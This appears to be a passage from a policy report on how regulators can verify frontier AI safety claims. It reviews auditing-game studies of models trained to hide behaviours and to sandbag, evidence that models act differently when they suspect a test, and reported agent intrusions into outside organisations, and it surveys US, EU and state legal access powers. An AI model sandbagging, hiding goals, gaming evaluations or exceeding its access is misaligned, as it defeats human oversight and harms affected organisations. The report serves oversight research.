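This is good evidence that deeper access can matter, but four teams are a very small sample. The API team also lacked both the weights and the data, so it is unclear which made the difference. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds a little evidence by having AI agents play the same game repeatedly, which people cannot do once they know the answer. A single agent won 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Winning depended heavily on both a search of the training data and interpretability tools, which try to translate activations into concepts a person can understand. However, Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so the scores may be unrepresentative.

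A larger experiment makes internals look less valuable. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models built from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The models were also trained not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and offered ten guesses about the behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which was black-box, raised that to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many fragments of text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format.

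White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones even under favourable conditions. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had undergone the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. They lowered it by about four percentage points on models with the stronger training. One technique that adjusted activations to make the model more honest cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because the model confessed to faults it did not have. On the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 points.

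These results do not show that a reviewer can do without access to the model's internals. They partly reflect the skill of the investigator, a small Claude model that often ignored useful tools or misread their findings. The experiment also left out searches of the training data, which had helped in the earlier game. The successful black-box tools require more access than a public chat service, which does not normally let users remove the chat format or write the first words of the model's reply. An authority could sensibly request an interface with these features early on, at little risk to the company's secrets.

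### When a model hides what it can do

Deeper access has a clearer benefit when a model may be sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities). In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a game at the UK AI Security Institute with two partner organisations. A red team prepared five models. Some performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret password. The password let the organisers confirm that the ability was still there. The other models did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models.

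In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, small programs that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. It classified one of the five models correctly. It judged all three honest models to be sandbagging and, in its report, it called one real sandbagger "the only model that should be deployed", according to *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*. The probes did better than the black-box methods and correctly raised suspicion about one sandbagger, but the distracting habits also set them off, so the team could not tell which results to trust.

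In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. The team's score rose only to two out of five. But training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

For a claim about dangerous capability, removing sandbagging matters more than detecting it. The reviewer needs to know what the model can do at full effort, and can find out without proving that it had been holding back. The reviewer therefore has a stronger case for requesting fine-tuning through an interface than for requesting access to activations. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for their own reasons. The red team trained its models directly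 to sandbag, which may also have made them harder to detect than models that learned to sandbag by accident.

### Trading access for queries and computing power

If a company refuses one kind of access, an authority might accept something else instead. Goyal, Cen and Ho tested this idea in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far into the model the auditor could access, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditing network was. "Data" in the title means queries and the model's responses, not the model's training corpus.

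In the first of three tasks, the auditor estimated how differently a simple model treated two groups of people on average. Seeing inside the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the auditing network was reasonably large. This makes sense because the difference is a property of the model's outputs. An authority checking such a claim should ask for generous query limits before it asks for access to the model's internals.

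In another task, the developer sometimes cheated by reporting the model's response to a different input. The researchers scored the auditor on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When the auditor saw only the model's final yes-or-no answers, it stayed at about 0.5, however many queries it had. Seeing the model's raw score as well improved the auditor's result by 0.08 on average. Adding the layer nearest the output improved it by a further 0.06, and adding the layer nearest the input by another 0.05. A dishonest company can easily swap answers, but it would have more trouble faking internal measurements that fit the question. This supports asking for some internals whenever the reviewer has to rely on the company's own interface, though the models in this task were tiny.

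In the last task, the auditor had to decide whether replies from four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights were lies. Access to the layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. More queries made up for some of the missing access, but not all of it. With 3,000 transcripts and no internals, the auditor scored 0.90, compared with 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it scored 0.98.

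These scores apply to the kind of lie the auditor had trained on, in which the model was instructed to deceive. On other kinds of lies, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and more data often lowered it. A company could therefore present a lie detector with near-perfect results that would miss much of the deception a regulator cares about. Reviewers need to test such a tool on lies its makers did not use.

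Diminishing returns from deeper layers give an authority some reason to begin with a narrow request. Goyal and colleagues did not test the value of holding weights or searching training data, so their finding does not extend to either. On Mistral, one of the four language models, deeper layers continued to help, so a requirement based on tests of one model may be wrong for another.

### The argument for white-box access

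The dispute over black-box testing began before most of this evidence existed. When Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access was insufficient, they relied mainly on what various techniques could do in principle and on experiments with models whose internals were open. Evaluation awareness has since given the argument a more specific basis.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators must now assume a model may recognise any test. In one of its examples, from a joint project with OpenAI, the belief of OpenAI's o3 model about being tested changed the behaviour that the test was meant to measure. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed passages in which o3 reasoned that it might be in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages.

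Reading a model's chain of thought reveals a suspicion of being tested only if the model writes it down. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's study of Mythos Preview, in which tools that read activations found unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model's written reasoning showed it in 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with that awareness, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to at least raw chains of thought, activations, fine-tuning and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. If a company has a way of making its model believe that a test scenario is real, evaluators should be able to use it too.

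Part of this case can be tested with less than white-box access. In the o3 experiment, researchers had to edit the model's reasoning text, which ordinary black-box access does not permit, but they did not need its activations. An authority could first request permission to edit the reasoning text and still run one of the most informative tests available.

The case for access to activations depends on methods that are promising but immature. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes training probes to predict from activations whether a model is being tested or in real use, and treating accurate predictions as a warning regardless of how the model behaves. But a model's activations may distinguish tests from real use without this affecting its behavior. Taylor and colleagues' probes raised false alarms, and the white-box tools in AuditBench sometimes misled the investigator.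 For now, activations are more useful for finding leads to investigate than for establishing that a safety claim is true. If a probe finds no problem, that should be treated as weak evidence in a safety case.

Most of the evidence on both sides also comes from models much smaller than frontier models, with behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can vary with how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether they apply to behaviour that arises naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that such narrow training leaves traces that make their models easier to audit than a real misaligned model. If so, even the low success rates in these games may be optimistic. This weakens confidence in white-box and black-box tools equally.

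Cost is a more practical objection. White-box work needs specialists, computing power and staff time at the company, and an authority with a fixed budget may learn more from a longer grey-box examination. Examining activations for every model update would be hard to justify. The expense is easier to justify for a model that acts with little supervision inside the company, since its safety case depends heavily on the claim that it has no hidden goals.

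Apollo Research also proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what a company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that they do not need it. This rule does not depend on settling the disagreements above. A company that cites activation measurements as evidence of good behaviour would have to let a reviewer repeat and vary them. If the company relied only on queries, a reviewer who wanted access to activations would have to explain which claim they could refute.

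## Legal powers to compel access in the United States

As of December 2026, no American agency has a power designed for checking an AI company's safety case. Congressional committees, state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, can order a company to hand over documents for other purposes. So can an agency conducting a survey under the Defense Production Act, if the president chooses. These powers are worded broadly enough to cover training data and arguably weights, but no court appears to have ruled on an order for a frontier model's weights.

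A subpoena can compel a company to hand over material that already exists, such as test transcripts, risk memos and access logs. It is much less clear that a subpoena could compel the company to build a helpful-only model, or to run an interface where officials fine-tune a model for weeks. Existing powers might therefore let a reviewer check much of what a company claims about data filtering or security, but little of what it claims about dangerous capabilities.

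### Powers written for other purposes

| Power | Trigger | Reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act survey | The president needs information to administer the Act or study the defence industrial base | Reports, records, testimony, and inspection of premises and property | Rests on a president's willingness to use it and on Congress renewing it |
| FTC section 6(b) order | The commission decides to study an industry; it needs no suspicion | Written reports and answers about a company's business and practices | Produces a study, with no power to stop a product |
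| FTC civil investigative demand | Reason to believe someone holds material relevant to a possible unfair or deceptive practice | Documents, stored data, physical items, written answers and testimony | The inquiry must concern a law that the FTC enforces |
| Congressional subpoena | A committee inquiry with a legislative purpose | Documents and testimony | Slow to enforce, and usually under the majority party's control |
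| State attorney general's subpoena | Usually a suspected breach of state consumer law | Documents, answers and testimony | State law and the reach of state courts |

The federal government has used the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, to collect safety information from frontier developers. In Executive Order 14110 (2023), President Biden directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies had to describe their training plans, security, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of their safety tests, but they did not have to supply the weights.

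Commerce ran a pilot survey and in September 2024 proposed a permanent rule. It would have required companies to report every quarter on training planned for the next six months and to answer follow-up questions within 30 days. Commerce never finalized the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The revocation did not change the statute, so a later president could use it again. Of the existing powers, the Act comes closest to allowing live tests, because it covers the inspection of property as well as records. Critics of the 2023 order argued that Congress meant the survey power for studying whether industry could supply the military, and that routine safety reporting went beyond that purpose. No court ruled on this. The survey power is also in a part of the Act that lapses unless Congress renews it. Wilful refusal carries up to a year in prison or a fine of at most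 $10,000, which alone would hardly deter a frontier developer.

The FTC has more experience compelling companies to provide information. In January 2024 it used section 6(b) of the FTC Act to question Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships. In September 2025 it used the same power to ask seven companies how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children. These orders work well for learning how an industry behaves, but the first study took a year to produce a report, and by then several of the models in use at the start were out of date.

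A civil investigative demand is better for checking a particular claim. In 2023 the FTC sent one to OpenAI, asking among other things about its training data and how it handled false statements about people. That November the commission authorised its staff to use such demands in AI investigations for ten years. If a company tells the public that its safeguards block help with weapons and its own tests show otherwise, the statement may be deceptive, and the FTC can demand the tests. Consumer law is harder to apply to a dangerous model that the company has never described to customers.

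Congress can ask about almost anything on which it might legislate, and its committees decide for themselves how far to respect claims of confidentiality or privilege. The difficulty is enforcing their demands. A Senate subcommittee subpoenaed documents from the chief executive of Backpage, a classified-advertising site, in October 2015 and did not get a court order for them until ten months later. A frontier developer may release several models in that time. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, expect many more subpoenas once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, although they were writing about Nvidia's chip sales.

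State attorneys general can investigate without federal action. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August 2026. Most such investigations begin under consumer protection law, and an out-of-state company can contest both the subpoena's scope and the state court's authority over it. A company can also argue that the demand is retaliatory. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order stopping the Texas attorney general from pursuing documents from Media Matters, a press watchdog, because the demand was probably retaliation for its reporting. A company could make a similar argument if an official publicly attacked it before opening an inquiry.

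### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to disclose information without a subpoena. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a large developer, with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk, uses third parties and secures its weights. It must then follow that framework, and it faces penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

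The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and risk summaries that the public may not see. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send summaries, normally every quarter, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. These summaries cover the period before release that outside testers usually miss, but the law gives the office no general right to the transcripts and memos behind them. A developer can redact trade secrets from its published documents but must keep the full version for five years, so an investigator with a subpoena would know that it exists.

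SB 53 may give regulators more information through employees than through official demands. It protects staff responsible for assessing risk if they report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger to the attorney general, and California's general labour law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation. A reviewer who receives a memo this way can use it to decide what else to request.

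*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while letting public bodies verify their claims. The statute provides more clearly for company discretion than for public verification. The report concludes that California needs a stronger evaluation system and more complete information about serious incidents.

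New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Kodama and Chen, it resembles SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it may have more experience examining unwilling companies than an emergency-services agency has.

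The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 shortly before June 2026, and Massachusetts lawmakers are considering S. 2630. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares such laws and finds four common elements: a safety framework, public disclosure of it (often with redactions), an assessment of dangerous capabilities, and measures to reduce the risk. Nearly all the frameworks it examined also require security measures, such as protecting weights from unauthorised access.

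Those elements do not include handing weights to the state. SB 53 leaves companies to guard their weights, and its incident rules cover unauthorised access to weights that leads to death or injury. That is a sensible priority for a state office with no secure place to keep weights. But a state official who doubts a company's account of its model has to rely on ordinary investigative powers.

### Federal testing by agreement

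At the start of June 2026, President Trump issued the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up voluntary federal reviews of models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) recounts that OpenAI published its own blueprint the next day, which went further by proposing to make federal evaluation before release mandatory.

The White House finished a framework for the voluntary tests in August, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the text. Secrecy may be reasonable for the test questions but is harder to justify for the terms of access. Without those terms, outsiders cannot tell whether federal testers receive a helpful-only model and raw chains of thought or only a few days with the finished product, so a statement that the government tested a model is difficult to interpret.

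AI companies made further promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with the president on 29 September. The accord is also voluntary, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will probably choose their auditors and negotiate what the auditors can see before the standards exist.

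"Voluntary" may understate the pressure on companies. Hashim and colleagues describe a proposed licensing law as formalising what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that companies feel unable to release an advanced model against the government's wishes. A public promise can also have some legal force, because a company that breaks one risks an FTC case for deception. But informal pressure gives a reviewer no fixed right to access, and it may depend on the company's relationship with the administration.

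In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups told Senate leaders in a letter that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". The groups wanted audits to be mandatory and independent. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, with its seven agreed questions, fairly illustrates their complaint.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress had passed none of the main proposals by 4 December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The four proposals below differ mainly in who examines the company and what happens after a bad finding.

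| Proposal | Who examines | What they examine | Power to stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers with a federal licence | In the July text, the company's safety framework, governance, monitoring and risk reduction | Government can block dangerous models under the revised bill | Introduced July 2026, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Advanced models, before approval | No release without approval | Introduced in the Senate, 3 December |
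| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Models, before internal or external use | Commerce Secretary can block release | Discussion draft, 2 December |
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators who register with the government | The company and its frontier models, periodically | Commerce must persuade a federal court | Unintroduced; Anthropic says it will revise it |

FRONTIER began as a broader draft in June 2026. Under that draft, large developers would have hired licensed auditors every six months and given them full access to records, personnel and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. "Systems" could plausibly include a model running on the company's computers, which would make this one of the strongest access clauses proposed. The draft would also have provided $100 million a year for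 CAISI, the federal testing centre, according to commentary by LawAI, a legal research organisation.

In July, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would create two levels of scrutiny. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would hire an independent auditor each year to check that it followed its own framework. A licensed verifier would assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. The bill's definition of that assessment covers the company's framework, governance, monitoring and response to risks, but does not mention weights or training data.

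Under the bill, giving a model to an outside party mainly for evaluation would not count as deploying it, so a company could share an unreleased model with a reviewer without triggering the duties that come with release. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would give verifiers a strong reason to insist on seeing whatever they need. The bill would also have Congress's audit office report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent of the industry, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum.

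The legal standard is less demanding than the one in most safety cases. Under the July text, a developer would have to reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A reviewer would therefore need evidence about benefits as well as risks, and a company could defend a risky model by predicting large benefits. Hashim and colleagues point out that the revised bill, now led by Representative Lori Trahan, still contains no binding federal safety standards.

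Anthropic's proposal became public in October, when Politico obtained a confidential copy. Evaluators would notify the Commerce Department of an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Labs could pay the evaluators, provided that payment did not depend on the results. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. He quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's warning that auditors would compete to be cheap and undemanding.

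That criticism seems right about access. A company will tend to choose the evaluator that asks to see less, and a registration form does not prevent this. Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than FRONTIER on company security and on models that escape containment. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the text put some of the company's existing ideas into legislative language and left out others it supports. The company promised to revise the draft's wording on overriding state law.

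The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, because government staff would test models themselves, before a company used them internally. It is also the only current bill with sponsors from both parties. One of them, the Republican Celeste Maloy, described it as bringing in "an outside set of eyes", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but the power to halt a model in an emergency would begin almost at once. During those 18 months, the government would lack a reliable way to find out whether a model was dangerous enough to halt.

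None of the three bills before Congress would override stronger state laws. FRONTIER's July version would have overridden them, as would Anthropic's draft. If one of the current bills passes, developers may face both federal evaluators and state reporting duties, and will probably ask to submit one set of documents for both.

### Demanding documents and entering premises

Any new law has to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The amendment restricts physical inspection much more than it restricts demands for documents.

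The leading case on documents is *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The FTC had ordered salt producers to stop certain pricing practices and then required them to file reports showing that they had complied. The producers called this a fishing expedition. The Supreme Court upheld the demand because an agency can investigate merely to assure itself that a company is obeying the law. The agency must have authority for the inquiry, make its demand specific enough and ask for information reasonably relevant to its purpose.

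An AI regulator with a suitable statute could usually meet this test. The obstacle today is the first condition, because no statute gives an agency authority over frontier safety as such. Relevance could matter more in a dispute over weights. A company might accept that a regulator needs to examine its model but argue that the regulator could learn the same thing by testing it on site, without the risk of theft. A judge could then narrow the order. A request tied to a specific claim in the company's safety case would be easier to defend than a request for everything the company has.

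Physical inspection has stricter rules. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), an Idaho contractor refused to let a workplace-safety inspector into the non-public part of his business. The Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant, but that he could get one without any suspicion of wrongdoing if the business had been chosen under a neutral inspection plan. An AI regulator could use such a plan, for example by inspecting every developer above a certain size once a year.

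Inspectors can sometimes enter closely regulated businesses without a warrant. *New York v. Burger* (1987) allowed this at a Brooklyn junkyard because the state had a substantial interest in stopping car theft, surprise inspections served that interest, and the statute limited when, where and what officers could inspect. *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) refused to extend the exception to hotels, noting that the Court had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. The city therefore had to give hotels a chance to contest a demand for guest records before punishing them for refusing.

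Frontier AI probably does not qualify either, because federal regulation of it has barely begun. A detailed licensing statute might change that, and the danger of catastrophe would give the government a stronger interest than it had in policing stolen car parts. A careful drafter still would not rely on that argument, and could give companies a quick way to challenge routine demands before a judge while reserving immediate entry for emergencies.

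Requiring a company to host embedded evaluators for months could also count as a taking of its property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property from farms by giving union organisers a right to enter them. But the Court said that a government can generally require access for health and safety inspections as a condition of a licence or similar benefit. A law that made hosting evaluators a condition of permission to release a model would therefore be more likely to survive a takings challenge than one that simply ordered companies to host them.

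### Trade secrets and compelled speech

The Constitution protects trade secrets, which can include a model's weights, as property. The Supreme Court decided this in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a dispute over safety data that Monsanto had submitted to get its pesticides approved. The government wanted to use some of the data when assessing competitors' products and to publish some of it.

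The result depended on the legal protections for confidentiality in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for material marked as a trade secret, so breaching that guarantee could be a taking that required compensation. From 1978, the statute specified how the government might use and disclose companies' data. Monsanto could then decide before submitting data whether approval was worth accepting those terms, and the Court found no taking for those submissions.

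An AI access law should therefore state from the start who will see the material, what they can do with it and what might become public. Letting an official read a secret in confidence reduces its value much less than publishing it, so the constitutional risk comes mostly from disclosure. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. The court would not let the state make companies give up the secrecy of their recipes as a condition of selling a lawful product.

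Companies may also object under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can more easily require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services. An incident report or test score should usually fit that category, but a company's opinion about how dangerous its model is might not.

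In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California found that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court objected to a requirement that online businesses assess whether their services exposed children to harmful content, even though the state would have received the assessments confidentially.

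Both laws involved judgements about lawful speech by users. A report on whether a model helps make nerve agents is closer to ordinary product safety, and courts may well treat it that way. A regulator is still safer relying as much as possible on records the company already keeps and on tests the regulator can observe. Demanding an existing risk memo raises fewer free-speech questions than ordering a company to write a new one, although companies may write less candid memos if regulators can demand them.

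### What officials can disclose

Companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust officials to keep secrets. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. Offenders can face a fine and up to a year in prison, and they must be dismissed. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that companies cannot sue under the Act but can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information.

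The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) made this exemption easier to use, because companies no longer have to prove that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The exemption applies at least when the company customarily keeps the information private and the government has assured it of confidentiality. Frontier developers would have little trouble meeting this standard for weights or unpublished training methods.

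The same protection makes it harder for outsiders to judge a regulator's work. If an agency approves a safety case based on secret evidence, journalists and rival experts may be unable to see why. FRONTIER's July text partly addressed this by having officials set standards for the reasons companies give when they redact published documents.

Trade-secret law also protects some employees who give information to the government. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016), anyone who confidentially discloses a trade secret to a government official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, is immune from liability for the disclosure. So far, only a few states have frontier safety rules that a company could violate. Elsewhere, an engineer who believes a model is dangerous but cannot identify a law the company has broken has weaker protection.

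Private evaluators need separate rules because the Trade Secrets Act mainly covers federal officers and employees, and so would not automatically bind an independent verifier's staff. FRONTIER's July text would require federal rules for submitting reports securely and protecting the trade secrets in them.

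## Legal powers in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to order the developer of a general-purpose AI model to let officials examine the model, and to fine a developer that refuses. No American agency has this power. Britain has an experienced testing institute but no law that makes companies cooperate with it. China reviews public AI services before launch, mainly to control their output to users.

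The Commission's power comes from the AI Act, a 2024 law that applies to any company placing a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into this category. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the weights. They must also produce much of the evidence that a safety case would contain, although the Act does not require a safety case by that name. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces these duties.

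### From a document request to a fine

The AI Office usually begins with informal talks about compliance, which the European Commission describes as "a first tool of choice". If these fall short, it can send a formal request under Article 91 for the technical documentation that every developer must keep, including how the company trained and tested the model and where its data came from. For a model with systemic risk, the documentation also includes the results of evaluations and adversarial testing. The Commission can also request any further information it needs to assess compliance. This could plausibly include full transcripts, incident logs and internal risk memos, provided the Commission ties its request to a duty in the Act.

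Before requesting documents or access to the model, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company about its internal tests and safeguards. The company cannot insist on one. The dialogue is useful because officials need to know which versions of a model exist before they can specify what they want to see.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, either to assess compliance when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then request access, stating the legal basis, reasons, deadline and fines for refusal.

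*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as designed to escalate in sequence. The first ground fits that description, but the second does not require the Commission to request documents beforehand. The second ground applies particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of outside experts that advises on enforcement. The panel can issue an alert by simple majority (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*).

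Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include ignoring a document request, supplying misleading information and denying access to a model. Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for Alphabet would exceed €9 billion. The US fine for failing to comply with a Defense Production Act survey is tiny by comparison.

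The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings before imposing a fine and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It must act within five years of the offence. Each new information request restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. In an emergency, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a violation, before it opens formal proceedings.

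### What an access order can include

Article 92 mentions access through an API "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what those means can be. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

A Commission order can require access to source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can let officials inspect and modify the system's state while they interact with it, so they could edit the model's reasoning text, a technique that proved informative in the o3 experiment. The order can also cover every level of access that the company gives its own employees, including a helpful-only model if staff work with one. The regulation does not explicitly require a company to build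 such a model if it has none, but officials with access to the weights could themselves try to remove the refusals.

The order must specify the technical means, conditions and deadline for access. The access must also suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a company could contest a demand for weights if queries would reveal what the Commission is checking. The Commission can set minimum connection speeds, and the company must not impose limits that materially impede the work. It therefore could not comply by offering an interface too slow for thousands of tests.

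The Commission can also require a company to switch off logging of its officials' activity, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This keeps the test questions secret from the company without giving the evaluator a copy of the weights. It also removes a security control, because the logs might reveal an evaluator stealing data or misusing a model without safeguards. An order could reduce that risk by having the Commission keep its own sealed record, though the regulation does not require one.

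Under the implementing regulation, each order can specify where and how officials examine the weights, so access does not necessarily mean receiving a copy. A company might argue that the Commission has exceeded its powers, because the Act mentions source code but not weights, and an implementing regulation cannot extend the law it is based on. The Commission could reasonably reply that the Act also allows access through "further appropriate technical means", a phrase that Parliament and the member states left broad.

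Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation mentions interviews or provides for unannounced visits to a developer's offices, although Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff.

### Outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It may choose them through an open call, from a standing list, by public procurement or directly from the Scientific Panel. The panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and most of them work in academia.

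When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a developer. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the company under review, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months, though such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. The Commission must assess an expert's information security before appointing them, and the expert must maintain it throughout the work. The company can object to an appointment, and the Commission can end one if the expert loses independence or fails to protect secrets.

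These conditions reduce private evaluators' dependence on the companies they assess, but they also shrink the already small pool of evaluators. METR and Apollo Research have much of the relevant experience because they have worked with frontier developers, and that work could count against them. An academic without such ties may never have handled an unreleased frontier model.

The AI Office's own staff cannot easily make up the difference. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. In July, the EU announced 38 more positions. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

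### Training data, internal models and the research exemption

Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation mentions access to a training corpus. Article 91 lets the Commission demand a description of the data and of how the company filtered it, but a description would not let a reviewer search for passages that the filter missed. For high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, the Act expressly gives authorities full access to training data sets. A developer could therefore argue that lawmakers knew how to grant this access and chose not to for general-purpose models.

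The Commission could argue that its list of access types is not exhaustive and that employee-level access may include the training corpus. This argument is weaker than the one for weights, because the regulation provides for access to "elements" of the model, and the training text is arguably not part of the model. A safety case that depends on data filtering may therefore be harder to check under EU law than one that depends on the model's behaviour.

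The Act may not cover models used only inside a company. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Its preamble adds that the duties should not apply to a developer's own model used for purely internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of a company's code might not meet the first condition, since customers depend on that code, but the company could argue that it does.

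The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model's release. This exemption became important in summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the exemption may put such tests beyond the Commission's reach. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

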